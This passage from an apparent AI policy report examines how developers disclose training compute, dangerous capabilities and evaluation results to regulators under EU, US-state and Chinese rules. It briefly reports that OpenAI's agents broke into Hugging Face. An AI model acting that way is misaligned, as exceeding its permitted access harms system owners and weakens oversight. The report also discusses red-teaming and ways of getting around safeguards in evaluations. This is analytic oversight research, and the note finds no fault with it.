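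Later testing suggests that the official would have been right to hurry. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published in December, compared the released model with a closed Anthropic model from June on three new simulated networks. The two performed about equally well, making Kimi K3.1 Pro the first open model at that level. Neither completed the institute's hardest network. The useful entry would have provided some evidence of this capability more than six weeks earlier.

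### Keeping the description from becoming an advertisement

The vague entry illustrates the common objection that companies will fill free-text fields with marketing. The EU form partly encourages this, because developers describe the intended uses as specified in their instructions, terms, documentation and "promotional or sales materials", so an official who requests the form may get a summary of the company's website.

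Rules against false statements help only a little. New York prohibits frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but the sentence "Moonshot has reduced its offensive cyber capabilities" is true if the comparison is with the version Moonshot didn't release. A lawyer could argue that the sentence misleads by omission, but would first have to find the figure for Kimi K3.

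Marketing can also contain useful facts. Maier points out that Moonshot's announcement was a launch post, not a technical report, and that nobody outside the company could check its numbers until the weights came out. He still found its account of measuring and reducing the model's hacking ability unusually frank. Such frankness can't be relied on, though, because the next company can leave that section out.

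One remedy is to replace free text with fixed categories. The *AI Foundation Model Transparency Act*, a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would have a federal regulator decide what information developers must provide and require a machine-readable format. A developer could comply through its usual model card if the card included all the required information. Officials could then sort hundreds of entries by category and see which developers had left fields blank. But any list goes out of date, so the form would still need a space for capabilities that the regulator had not anticipated.

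Another approach is to name the dangerous capabilities and ask about each one. A bill introduced in the House on 25 June 2026 would make frontier developers report their models' dangerous capabilities, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026). The bill appears to be the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), which would require officials to describe the reporting categories clearly. When setting the thresholds, officials would have to give particular weight to whether a model was capable of the activities the bill names. Developers would have seven days to report once they knew or reasonably believed that such an activity had occurred.

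Specific questions are much harder to answer with a slogan than general requests such as "Describe the model's cyber capabilities". A form could instead ask, "Can the model, without human help, take over a small and poorly defended company network once it has initial access?" A developer can answer that with yes or no, and UK AISI and CAISI were able to answer almost exactly this question about Kimi K3 (yes, on one attempt in ten). The form should also allow "not tested" as an answer. Otherwise a developer that had never tested for the capability might write "no", and the official couldn't distinguish that from a "no" based on careful testing.

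The strictest remedy is to require developers to support every claim with a test result and the conditions of the test. This is more burdensome for the developer, and it would be excessive for a claim that a model writes good marketing copy. It seems reasonable for the few capabilities that could cause serious harm, and for any limitation that a provider relies on to avoid the systemic-risk class.

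Even accurate evidence can mislead if the company chooses the comparison. Moonshot could have supported its vague sentence with two genuine figures, 90.5% and 81%, and the official would still have thought the danger had gone down. A field requiring the previous model's score on the same test, which Moonshot already had, would have prevented this.

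## Reporting training compute and training time

European and American legislators use training compute to decide which models their laws cover, partly because a developer can estimate it before training starts but can't test a model's capabilities until the model exists. Developers report compute as a single figure, but it is hard to decide which operations to count and what an official can conclude from the figure.

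The annex to the European Commission's 2025 guidelines describes two common methods for calculating training compute, one based on the chips and the other on the model. Developers may choose their own method.

### Counting from the chips

The hardware method multiplies four numbers: the number of chips used, the number of seconds they ran, each chip's peak operations per second, and the average share of that peak the chips reached. This share, called utilisation, is usually well below 100% because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or other chips.

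Suppose Larkfield trains a mid-sized model, Larkfield Lite, on 20,000 chips for 90 days, or 7,776,000 seconds. Each chip has a peak speed of 10^15 operations per second, about the same as Nvidia's H100, and the average utilisation is 40%. The training compute is then:

20,000 × 7,776,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 ≈ 6.2 × 10^25 operations

The whole cluster performs 8 × 10^18 operations per second, so the run crosses the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations after about two weeks. If Larkfield continued the run, it would cross the American threshold of 10^26 after about 145 days.

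Larkfield can take the number of chips and the running time from its logs or its cloud bill, and the peak speed from the manufacturer's data sheet. Utilisation needs more care because Larkfield has to measure it during the run. The Commission assumes 50% in its own examples, but using that figure here would give 7.8 × 10^25, which is a quarter too high.

The peak speed also depends on how precise the arithmetic is. An H100 performs about twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, and the Commission counts operations the same at any precision. If Larkfield switched to 8-bit training with the same chips, utilisation and schedule, its total would double to about 1.2 × 10^26, though the model might be only a little better. The problem may grow with newer hardware, since the ratio is 4.4 on Nvidia's Rubin chips, according to Vladimir Nesov's LessWrong reply to backslashN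 (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform*.

### Counting from the model

The architecture method ignores the chips and works out how much arithmetic the training required. For many language models, a good approximation is:

training compute ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of training tokens

The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter needed to train on each token. Predicting the token takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. If Larkfield Lite has 500 billion parameters and Larkfield trained it on 20 trillion tokens, the result is 6 × (5 × 10^11) × (2 × 10^13) = 6 × 10^25 operations, which is within 4% of the hardware estimate. Because the two calculations use different records, a large gap between them would suggest that Larkfield had made a mistake, such as leaving out a month of chip use.

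Under the formula, training compute depends on the amount of training data as well as the model's size, so a larger model can take less compute to train. One of the Commission's examples is a model with 600 million parameters and 36 trillion training tokens, which took 1.3 × 10^23 operations. Another had 3.8 billion parameters, more than six times as many, but took only 7.5 × 10^22 operations because its developer trained it on far less data.

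The approximation works for dense models, which use all their parameters on every token. Many recent models are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their parameters on each token. If such a model has 2 trillion parameters but uses 250 billion per token, putting the larger number into the formula overstates the compute eightfold. The Commission's general version avoids this by multiplying the number of passes through the network by the number of operations the model actually performs in each pass.

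Very long training texts cause the opposite error, because relating each token to the others takes extra computation. The Commission says this computation is negligible if the number of parameters is much larger than a twelfth of the number of tokens in the input. That appears to be a mistake, because the 2020 scaling laws paper the Commission cites (Kaplan et al.) sets the condition on the model's width, the length of the list of numbers that represents each token. Even a tiny model would meet the Commission's condition. For a model with a width of 16,000 and training texts of 100,000 tokens, the extra computation adds about 50%, so the simple formula would miss a third of the total.

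### What belongs in the total

The AI Act counts computation from activities "intended to enhance the capabilities of the model" before deployment. The Commission interprets this as a general rule to include everything that contributed to the model's capabilities. Here is how the rule would apply if Larkfield Lite's development had gone beyond its 90-day run:

| What Larkfield did | Operations | Include it? |
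|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 6.2 × 10^25 | Yes |
| Generating private practice texts, of which it discarded nine-tenths | 1.0 × 10^25 | Yes, all of it |
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | 3.0 × 10^25 | Yes |
| Training a reward model, which scores the main model's answers | 0.1 × 10^25 | No |
| Small experiments to find efficient settings | 2.0 × 10^25 | No |
| An earlier pre-training run that failed | 0.8 × 10^25 | Probably not |
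| Safety tests | 0.1 × 10^25 | No |

Larkfield would report 1.0 × 10^26 operations, although it used 1.3 × 10^26 in all.

The discarded texts count because Larkfield had to generate them to select the good ones. If Larkfield made the practice texts publicly accessible, it could leave out the computation that produced them, since the Commission thinks such data may be impossible to distinguish from other public data. A developer just above a threshold might therefore get below it by publishing a data set it generated.

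Whether a failed run counts toward reported training compute depends on what the developer keeps. The annex excludes computation that helps only through the lessons people learn from it, such as exploratory research. A failed run seems to fit this description if Larkfield threw away the weights. If Larkfield restarted from a saved copy of the weights, it would have to include the operations that went into that copy.

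In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task, and the training software adjusts the model's parameters to make the successful ones more likely. The annex doesn't discuss these attempts, but they resemble the practice texts, so Larkfield should probably count the compute used for failed attempts too. It could easily miss that compute if it used the simple formula and entered only the tokens from attempts it trained on.

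The American definitions are less detailed. California and New York count the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification, but they don't mention generating data. Including the compute used to generate the practice texts raises Larkfield Lite's total from 9.2 × 10^25 to 1.02 × 10^26, which makes it a frontier model. Neither state has published guidance as detailed as the Commission's, so Larkfield's lawyers would have to decide whether to include it.

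Even in the EU, one model can have two correct training compute totals. A provider uses the broad count to assess whether its model has systemic risk. For other purposes, such as deciding whether a small model is general-purpose, the provider counts only the operations that directly contributed to updating the parameters.

The Commission accepts an estimate if, in the provider's best judgement, it is accurate to within 30%. A provider that estimates 8 × 10^24 operations could therefore have used as many as 1.04 × 10^25, which is above the threshold for systemic risk. The guidelines don't require the provider to notify the Commission merely because the margin of error crosses the threshold, but the provider must keep tracking its total compute.

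### Three thresholds

The table below shows what the main thresholds would mean for Larkfield's cluster, assuming that it pays $2 an hour for each chip.

| Training compute | Legal effect | Time on 20,000 chips | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^23 | The Commission generally treats a language model as general-purpose | 3.5 hours | $140,000 |
| 10^25 | The EU presumes systemic risk | 14.5 days | $14 million |
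| 10^26 | California and New York treat the model as a frontier model | 145 days | $140 million |

The Commission set the threshold at 10^23 operations because developers typically use about that many to train a model with a billion parameters on a large amount of data. It also considers what the model does, so a model that only transcribes speech isn't general-purpose, even if its developer used 10^24 operations to train it.

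A technical reason for the American threshold is harder to find. Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) traces the threshold to President Biden's 2023 executive order, which set it at a level no model on the market had reached. xAI's Grok 3, released in February 2025, was the first to pass it. The threshold was meant for a handful of exceptional models, but the research group Epoch AI projects that about 30 notable models will have passed it by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

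New York's legislators originally added a second condition, that the computation for a frontier model must have cost more than $100 million. This condition would have excluded more models as computation became cheaper, and the March 2026 amendments removed it.

The EU and California also differ in how easily they can change their compute thresholds. The AI Act lets the Commission adjust its threshold by delegated act, a form of secondary legislation, to reflect better algorithms or hardware. The Center for Data Innovation points out that California's law requires only an annual reassessment of its definition.

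### How the EU collects compute, time and energy

A provider whose model reaches 10^25 operations must report the model's training compute to the Commission in the notification, to two significant figures, and describe how it estimated the figure. The provider should make its first estimate before the large pre-training run begins. For Larkfield Lite, the Commission could therefore have the figure more than three months before Larkfield had a finished model.

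The fuller account belongs in the technical documentation, which officials see only on request. The form by Oliver and Bommasani, in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, gives the AI Office more exact figures than national authorities:

| Field | AI Office | National authorities |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Two significant figures | Order of magnitude |
| Training time | Calendar days and chip-days, to at least one significant figure | One of four ranges, from under one month to over six |
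| Energy used in training | Megawatt-hours, to two significant figures | The same |
| Number of parameters | Two significant figures | One of eight ranges |
| Size of the training data | Two significant figures | One significant figure |

Companies that build products on the model get the range for the number of parameters, but nothing on compute, training time or energy.

The term "order of magnitude" is ambiguous. Larkfield's 90-day run took 6.2 × 10^25 operations. Larkfield could drop the 6.2 and write 10^25, or round to the nearest power of ten and write 10^26. If two companies used the same amount of compute but different rounding methods, a national official comparing their forms might see a tenfold difference.

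### What training time adds

The number of chip-days is the most useful part of the time field because the developer also has to name the type of chip, which lets an official check the reported compute. Larkfield's run took 1.8 million chip-days, which it could enter as 2 × 10^6. At peak speed, 2 million chip-days would yield 1.7 × 10^26 operations, so the reported 6.2 × 10^25 implies a plausible utilisation of about 36%. If Larkfield had instead reported 9 × 10^24 operations, which is below the EU threshold, the implied utilisation would be 5%, and an official would have good reason to ask why it was so low.

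The check works only if both figures cover the same work. If Larkfield reported the full 1.0 × 10^26 operations, including reinforcement learning and generated data, but gave the chip-days for pre-training alone, the implied utilisation would rise to about 59% and an honest filing would look suspicious. The form therefore requires developers to describe the period they measured.

Training time also helps an official judge the size of a developer's hardware. Larkfield could perform 10^25 operations by running 20,000 chips for two weeks or 1,000 chips for about nine and a half months. The models might be equally capable, but a company with 20,000 chips could train another within weeks. Training time alone isn't enough to judge the size of a cluster, since a large one and a small one could both run for three months.

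Energy use can provide a further check if the developer measures it. If each of Larkfield's chips used 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling, the run would have consumed about 60,000 megawatt-hours, and an official could compare that with the electricity bill. But the form also lets developers estimate energy from their computing resources. Such an estimate couldn't confirm the figures it was based on, because it would repeat any error in them. A developer that rents its chips and can't get the needed information from the supplier may enter "N/A" and state what is missing.

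Developers have reasonable grounds to keep these figures from competitors. The compute total and the chip-days together show how efficiently a company's engineers run its cluster. With the number of parameters and tokens as well, a rival could see how the company balanced model size against the amount of data, which may have taken many expensive experiments to work out. Giving national authorities ranges instead of exact figures limits the damage if one of them has a leak. It also prevents them from doing the utilisation check, since a range of one to three months covers a threefold difference in time and omits the number of chips.

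### Laws that use the figure without collecting it

California and New York use training compute to define a frontier model but don't require developers to report the figure, so each developer calculates it and decides whether its model qualifies. If Larkfield decided that its practice texts didn't count and Larkfield Lite was below 10^26, it would publish no transparency report for the model, and nothing in its filings would prompt an official to question the decision. Even if DIGIT added a compute field to the disclosure statement, only large frontier developers would have to fill it in, so a company that wrongly thought it was below the threshold would not do so.

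The lack of a figure also makes the threshold harder to set. On 30 November 2026, David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, criticised a proposal to lower the American threshold to 10^25 FLOPs, arguing that it would burden smaller developers. He put the leading models at around 10^27, a hundred times higher (EconoTimes, *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, 2026). Four days later, a leading laboratory published information that cast doubt on that estimate.

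### Anthropic's disclosure

*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) is mainly about a measure other than compute. In it Kaplan, by then Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. That total includes reinforcement learning and other training after the main run. Many of the models used "considerably less", as quoted by backslashN. Some of the models under 10^26 set new performance records, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026).

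Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish said the same day that outsiders had generally guessed too high, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report. Nesov, for example, had guessed that the first version of Claude Opus 4 took about 3 × 10^26 operations in 8-bit arithmetic. After the disclosure, he halved his estimate of the hardware and concluded that Anthropic had probably trained in 16-bit arithmetic, which also lowers the count. If a careful outsider can be wrong by a factor of three or more, officials can't rely on public estimates to find the models their laws cover.

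The American laws could still apply to Anthropic, because the statement covers only "most" models. The largest could be above 10^26, and Nesov thinks that Claude Fable and Mythos probably are. One such model is enough to make Anthropic a frontier developer, and its revenue makes it a large one, so it would have to register with New York and publish a safety framework.

The gap is in the duties for individual models. A developer doesn't need to publish a transparency report for a model trained with less than 10^26 operations, even if it is among the most capable. Anthropic publishes long reports on its models anyway, but another company could stop publishing them. The law may also fail to cover accidents. Pho (2026) reported in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the state's law didn't apply when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. McCandlish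 blames the reliance on the 10^26 threshold.

Anthropic supported a compute threshold of 10^26 as a starting point when California was writing its law. Since June 2026 it has recommended 10^25 for large developers' models. McCandlish thinks the change could affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because the company believes it trains more efficiently than they do and so has more models between the two thresholds. The restriction to large developers addresses part of Sacks's objection. A start-up that spent $14 million on a training run would exceed the compute threshold but be exempt from the stricter rules if its revenue was low enough.

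### How quickly a threshold goes out of date

Better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with less computation. To estimate how fast this happens, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, first placed 179 models on a single capability scale, using 1,324 scores from 38 benchmarks. They then estimated how much capability extra training compute adds by comparing models within three families of Meta's Llama models, since the models in a family share the same algorithms and data but differ in training compute. They attributed any improvement among the most advanced models that growth in compute couldn't explain to better algorithms.

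The central estimate is that the compute needed for a given capability falls about sixfold each year. A model that needed 10^26 operations would need 1.7 × 10^25 a year later and 2.8 × 10^24 after two years. At this rate, the requirement falls tenfold in about 15 months, so lowering the American threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 would make up for only that much progress. Biden's order set the 10^26 threshold more than three years ago.

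The estimate is very uncertain. The first Llama family implies a fivefold fall each year, Llama 2 fourfold and Llama 3.1 twentyfold, and the full range runs from no improvement to fiftyfold. A tenfold fall would take 20 months at the fourfold rate and nine months at the twentyfold rate. Ho and colleagues were suspicious of the Llama 3.1 result but had no strong reason to leave it out. They also assumed that efficiency improves equally fast for small and large training runs, which they didn't have enough data to test. But Anthropic's disclosure makes the bottom of the range hard to believe, since the company advanced the frontier in 2026 with models below a threshold that Grok 3 had passed in early 2025.

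Whether a compute threshold should fall or rise over time depends on the law's purpose. California and New York target catastrophic risk, which they define by a fixed number of deaths and injuries or amount of damage. If a certain level of skill in biology is dangerous, it stays dangerous when the compute needed to reach it falls, so the threshold should fall too. The EU defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, so its threshold could reasonably rise if developers keep using more compute for those models. Epoch AI's projection of more than 200 models by 2030 is a serious problem for the EU's aim but a much weaker objection to a law about fixed dangers, because all 200 might be dangerous.

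Changing the compute threshold wouldn't solve every problem, because distilled models such as Quillon's and reasoning models such as o1 owe much of their ability to computation that isn't counted in their own training totals. Equally capable models may therefore be subject to different rules, as the Center for Data Innovation points out.

### Why legislators still use compute

The best argument for using compute is that officials can get the figure early enough to act on it. Larkfield must estimate its compute before the main training run, when there is no model yet to test for hacking ability. The Commission calls compute an "imperfect proxy" for generality and capability, but considers a criterion that includes it the most suitable approach at present.

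Training compute is also harder to dispute than capability. A test result depends on the prompts, the tools, the number of attempts and how hard the testers tried, so a developer that wants a low score can test less thoroughly. Training compute can be established from invoices, chip logs and a formula. An authority could settle the disputes over practice texts and 8-bit arithmetic with a short set of rules.

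Pretraining loss, the main subject of Kaplan's article, would be harder to standardise. It measures how well a model predicts text before its later training. In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed that laboratories set shared limits based partly on this measure. Kaplan considers loss an excellent research tool but sees drawbacks in basing a limit on it. Companies calculate it on different texts, so their figures aren't directly comparable. It also doesn't reflect what reinforcement learning adds. Radar Digital reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. A compute total that includes reinforcement learning would at least show that Anthropic had done more training.

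More compute also still increases capability when the algorithms stay the same. In Ho and colleagues' results, a tenfold increase in compute raises a model by about 0.39 points on their scale, while the frontier rises by 0.55 points a year. Nesov reasons similarly in reply to backslashN, who considered Anthropic's disclosure bad news for proposed international agreements that rely on verifying compute. Nesov argues that if Anthropic used 3 × 10^26 operations for the first Fable model and its newest methods are three times as efficient, it would still need about 10^26 to make an equally capable model today. Both of Nesov's numbers are guesses, and another year of progress at the sixfold rate would reduce the requirement to well below 10^26.

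These arguments support using compute as a first filter, but they don't justify exempting a model from all scrutiny because its total is low. The Center for Data Innovation wants Congress to have federal experts write a definition based on capabilities and update it regularly. McCandlish would also consider capabilities, along with how much AI is speeding up research. The AI Act already considers both compute and capabilities through its rules on designation and exceptions.

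A per-model total also leaves out the experiments companies run to find better algorithms. Larkfield's experiments took 2.0 × 10^25 operations, a third as many as pre-training, and nobody outside the company would know about them. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that laboratories publish how they divide their computing power among activities. If a company moved a growing share into research, officials might expect its next models to need less compute, and could reconsider the threshold before those models arrived.

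To revise a threshold sensibly, officials need to compare compute totals with capabilities across many models. The Commission should be able to do this for models above 10^25 operations, because providers must send it the totals and it can request the test results. California and New York would first have to change their rules, but the change would be small because a developer that has worked out whether its model is above 10^26 operations already has the total.

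## Reporting the results of internal and external tests

Officials need test results to compare a model's training compute with its abilities. Developers have many results from pre-release tests to report, but officials can't interpret a result without knowing how the test was run.

### Kinds of test

Anyone can obtain the tasks in a public benchmark, such as mathematics problems with an answer key. If Larkfield tests Larkfield 4 on such a benchmark, an official can compare its score with those of other models.

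A test for a dangerous capability measures whether the model can do something that would cause serious harm in the wrong hands, such as troubleshooting work on a virus. Many of these tests are benchmarks too, but their makers often keep the questions private because published questions can end up in a model's training data and some would be useful to an attacker.

In adversarial testing, or red-teaming, testers have no fixed set of questions and change their approach as they learn what works. Finding nothing in two days is much weaker evidence than finding nothing in six weeks, so a filing should state how long the testers tried.

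A test of safeguards measures the protections around a model. Larkfield might have testers try 500 times to get hacking help from Larkfield 4 despite its filters, and count how many attempts succeed. Even if very few do, the model could still be very capable at hacking.

An uplift study is a trial in which some people get the model and others get only ordinary tools such as a search engine. Suppose 12 of 20 novices complete a laboratory planning task with Larkfield 4, and 5 of 20 do so without it. The success rate is 35 percentage points higher with the model, but with groups this small, the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from about 6 to 64 points.

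McKernon and colleagues sort tests by purpose: capability, safety, security, and alignment (how well a model's goals match those of its users). They don't want a registry to require any particular test yet, because no existing test can show that something as flexible as a foundation model is safe. A compulsory test could also lead the public to trust a model merely because it had passed. They would add requirements as the tests improve.

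Until then, they suggest that a registry request seven things: the types of test, the methods, the main scores, the result on each question, the outcome of red-teaming, the risks found and their proposed remedies, and any mismatch between the model's behaviour and its intended goals. The result on each question is the most unusual request and could be very useful. If Larkfield 4 answered 70 of 100 biology questions correctly, an official would want to know whether the 70 included every question about making a virus spread more easily.

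### What makes a test external

A filing should state who chose the external tests, what access the testers had, who paid them and who could publish the results. For example, a developer might pay a consultancy to run the developer's own questions through the public API for three days, and keep the right to approve the report. A government institute might instead choose its own tests, work for five weeks on a version of the model without safeguards, and publish what it finds. Both tests are external, but the institute's results are much better evidence.

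Testers' access to models has received the most attention. A tester with black-box access can send the model prompts and read its answers but can't look inside it. In *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, Tlaie and Farrell (2025) argue that evaluators need to go beyond this, because understanding a model's internal workings can uncover hidden risks.

The safety chapter of the EU's code of practice, published in full on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires signatories to give external evaluators adequate access. Where appropriate, this includes access to the model's internal activity, its written reasoning and the version with the fewest safeguards. The chapter suggests that at least 20 business days is enough time for most tests. A company can't store or analyse the evaluators' prompts and the model's answers without the evaluators' permission, which makes it harder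 to train the model on the questions before the next test.

The code also protects the evaluators' control over publication, subject to any confidentiality agreement. Larkfield would attach the evaluators' available reports to its filing but would not have to endorse them.

A testing firm that depends on contracts from developers has a reason to avoid upsetting them, but a firm without such contracts may not be able to afford the work. Some independent researchers test models without a contract, and the developer may object to the testing. A group of experts advising California recommended safe harbours for AI evaluators, similar to the legal protection that outside cybersecurity testers have. According to Inside Global Tech's *California Frontier AI Working Group Issues Final Report on Frontier Model Regulation* (2025), the group called third-party risk assessments "essential".

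### What developers have to report

Section 2 of Annex XI to the EU AI Act, as published by artificialintelligenceact.eu, allows the provider of a model with systemic risk to base the test results in its technical documentation on public test protocols or other methods. The provider must also explain how it identifies the model's limitations. The adversarial testing requirement covers "internal and/or external" work, so Larkfield could satisfy it without outside testers.

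The *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* explains that the code's safety chapter covers these items. The safety chapter requires far more than the annex. Each signatory sends the AI Office a Model Report with all test results relevant to understanding the systemic risks. The report must describe the tasks, the scoring and the steps taken to bring out the model's full abilities. Where possible, it compares the scores with human scores, and it also compares them across model versions and test settings.

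The report must include at least five randomly chosen examples of what the model received and produced in each relevant test, and the AI Office can ask for more. Five examples would quickly show an official whether the questions were trivial, but they could easily miss rare behaviour. If a model did something alarming in 10% of runs, five random examples would include it only 41% of the time (1 − 0.9^5).

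Signatories must arrange external tests as well as internal ones, with two exceptions. The first applies if a company can't find qualified external evaluators despite searching early, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days. The second applies if the model is at least as safe as one the company has already assessed. To show this, the company must find that the model scores no higher than the older one on quick benchmarks, apart from negligible or harmless differences, and it must have no other reason to expect more risk. This second exception avoids pointless testing of small updates, but it relies heavily on how well the quick benchmarks measure danger.

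California and New York require much less of large frontier developers, who must publish only summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, including the extent to which outside evaluators took part. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* notes that a company can put this information in a longer system card and redact parts of it to protect trade secrets or public safety. Neither state requires the developer to report the number of questions, the tools or the margin of error. A developer might well meet the requirement on outside evaluators by writing "An outside firm reviewed our biology tests and agreed with our conclusions," although this omits who chose the tests and what the firm saw.

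*Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on California's law, describes the approach as trusting companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence, while government bodies check their claims. It concludes that California will need to strengthen its "evaluation and assessment ecosystem". That seems right, since officials can't check much if they have only a short summary and no testers.

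China is the only one of these jurisdictions to set pass marks. Its national standard for generative AI services, GB/T 45654-2025, has applied since 1 November 2025 and lists 31 risks, including political content, discrimination and breaches of privacy. The provider builds three banks of questions and draws random samples from them:

| Question bank | Minimum size | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
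| Questions covering all 31 risks | 2,000 | 1,000 | At least 90% of answers acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | 300 | Refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the model should answer | 500 | 300 | Refuses no more than 5% |

The questions the model should answer cover subjects such as Chinese history, culture and political institutions, which a cautious model might avoid altogether. They prevent a provider from passing with a model that refuses every question. The provider can run the assessment itself or hire someone else.

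These numbers make filings easy to compare, but unlike Western tests for dangerous capabilities, they don't measure what a model is able to do. A model that could break into a bank's network would pass if it refused to do so. Each company also writes its own questions, so one company's 92% may be easier to achieve than another's.

| Scheme | Results reported | Prescribed tests | External testers |
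|---|---|---|---|
| EU, Annex XI | Evaluation results and methods; measures for adversarial testing | None | Optional |
| EU, code of practice | All results relevant to systemic risks, with methods and random examples | None, but methods must be state of the art | Required, with two exceptions |
| California and New York, large developers | Summaries of catastrophic risk assessments | None | Developer states how far they took part |
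| China, generative AI standard | Pass and refusal rates | Question banks with pass marks | Optional |

### Why a bare score says little

Humanity's Last Exam is a benchmark of about 2,500 very difficult questions from many academic fields. When Phan and colleagues introduced it in *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), the best model scored 8% on the full set. In November 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 74.2% with tools. A month earlier, the independent tester Artificial Analysis published a score of 68% for Claude Opus 5.5 in *Announcing Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5* (2026).

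Fable 5.2 scored 74.2% on Humanity's Last Exam, while Opus 5.5 scored 68% on HLE-Diamond, a refined set of 1,000 questions that the benchmark's makers issued later. Refining a test can remove questions with wrong answer keys, which no good model would get right, or change the balance of subjects, so it's unclear whether Opus 5.5 would have done better or worse on the original. If a register listed both results only as "Humanity's Last Exam", an official might conclude that Fable 5.2 was better by about six points.

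The official would also need to know whether both models had the same tools. A model with a calculator and a search engine can answer questions that it couldn't answer without them, and it might find a published copy of the test. The developer should state which tools the model had and whether pages containing the answers were blocked.

A score of 68% on 1,000 questions has a margin of error of about 2.9 points, and a score of 74.2% on 2,500 questions has a margin of about 1.7 points. Sampling error alone is too small to explain the 6.2-point gap. The margins are calculated as if the questions were a random sample of all similar questions, and they don't account for differences between the tests or the testers.

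The number of attempts can have a much larger effect on the score. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) mentions "pass@5" results in developers' reporting on weapons-related tests. This measure counts a task as solved if at least one of five attempts succeeds. If a model has a 30% chance of solving each task on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, it would score about 30% with one attempt and 83% with five (1 − 0.7^5). The five-attempt score may be the right one to use for an attacker who can recognise a good answer, while the one-attempt score may be right for an office worker who can't.

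The answer format of a test can hide a model's progress. OpenAI's report on its o3 model gave a score of 59% on the Virology Capabilities Test, the same as for the earlier o1. OpenAI asked the models to pick one correct answer to each question. SecureBio, which made the test, later used a harder format in which the models had to identify every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% against o1's 35%. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, suggest that scores in the easier format may have reached a ceiling. An official who saw only the 59% scores would have thought o3 no more capable than o1 in virology.

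Readers also need a baseline to interpret a score. Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro compared the model's results on six chemical and biological tests with those of earlier Gemini models. This showed that the model had improved, but not whether its performance was worrying. Reed and colleagues added scores from human experts and found that the model beat the experts on three tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the other three. The comparison is imperfect because the experts had taken a harder version of the virology test.

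Humanity's Last Exam has no equally simple human baseline, since no one person is an expert in all its subjects. Before an official compares two scores, each entry should include at least the following:

| Item | Example for Larkfield 4 |
|---|---|
| Model version | The version released on 3 March, with safeguards off |
| Test version | HLE-Diamond, all 1,000 questions |
| Tools | Calculator and web search; pages with answers blocked |
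| Attempts | One per question |
| Prompting | Standard instructions, with a limit of 50,000 tokens per answer |
| Result and error | 66%, plus or minus 2.9 points |
| Human baseline | None, because the subjects vary too widely; compared with Larkfield 3 instead |

### STREAM, a standard for reporting tests

McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, turned requirements like these into a published standard, which they developed with advice from 23 experts in government, companies, universities and civil society. It covers benchmarks for chemical and biological capabilities and has 28 criteria in six groups:

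| Group | What the developer should report |
|---|---|
| Relevance to a threat (3) | The capability measured and the threat it relates to; which scores would show that the capability is present or absent; an example question with an answer |
| Construction and grading (9) | Number of questions; answer format and scoring; how the answer key was made and checked. For human grading: who the graders were, how they worked, how far they agreed. For automated grading: the model used, how it graded, whether anyone checked its grades |
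| Elicitation (3) | Exact model versions; safeguards active and attempts to get around them; prompting, tools and computing limits |
| Performance (3) | Average, maximum or other suitable scores; margin of error and number of runs; results under other conditions |
| Baseline (5) | With a human baseline: the participants and their qualifications, their scores, their time and resources. Without one: the reason, and another basis for comparison |
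| Interpretation (5) | Conclusions about capability and risk; what results would have changed them; predictions for the near future; time available to consider the results before release; important uncertainties or disagreements |

Not every criterion applies to every test. For example, the criteria for human graders do not apply if automated graders marked the answers. Normally, at most 23 criteria apply to one test.

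Each criterion is worth half a point at the minimum level and a full point at the higher level. Suppose Larkfield wrote, "Larkfield 4 scored 60% on our 50-question multiple-choice virology test, compared with 57% for experts." This sentence would get a full point for the number of questions and half a point each for the answer format, the model's score and the human score, for a total of 2.5 out of about 20. It would get nothing for the margin of error, which it leaves out. On a test this short, that margin is nearly 14 percentage points, so the model's three-point lead over the experts could easily be due to chance.

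Under the criteria on elicitation, developers should describe the safeguards in place when they report results, because filters can make a dangerous model look harmless. But removing safeguards doesn't always raise the score. McCaslin and colleagues point out that OpenAI's o1 did slightly better on two chemical and biological tests with its safety training than without it. The extra training that makes a model stop refusing may also damage its other abilities. Testing both versions is therefore safer than assuming that one of them shows the model's full ability.

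The most demanding criterion is probably the one that requires the developer to say what would have changed its conclusion. To earn full credit, the developer must also state whether it registered this answer in advance, either publicly or with a credible outsider. For example, Larkfield might tell the British AI Security Institute in January that it would move Larkfield 4 to a higher risk tier if the model beat the average expert on two tests. If the model then beat the average expert on three, Larkfield could still argue that the tests were too easy, but the Institute would know that it had changed its mind.

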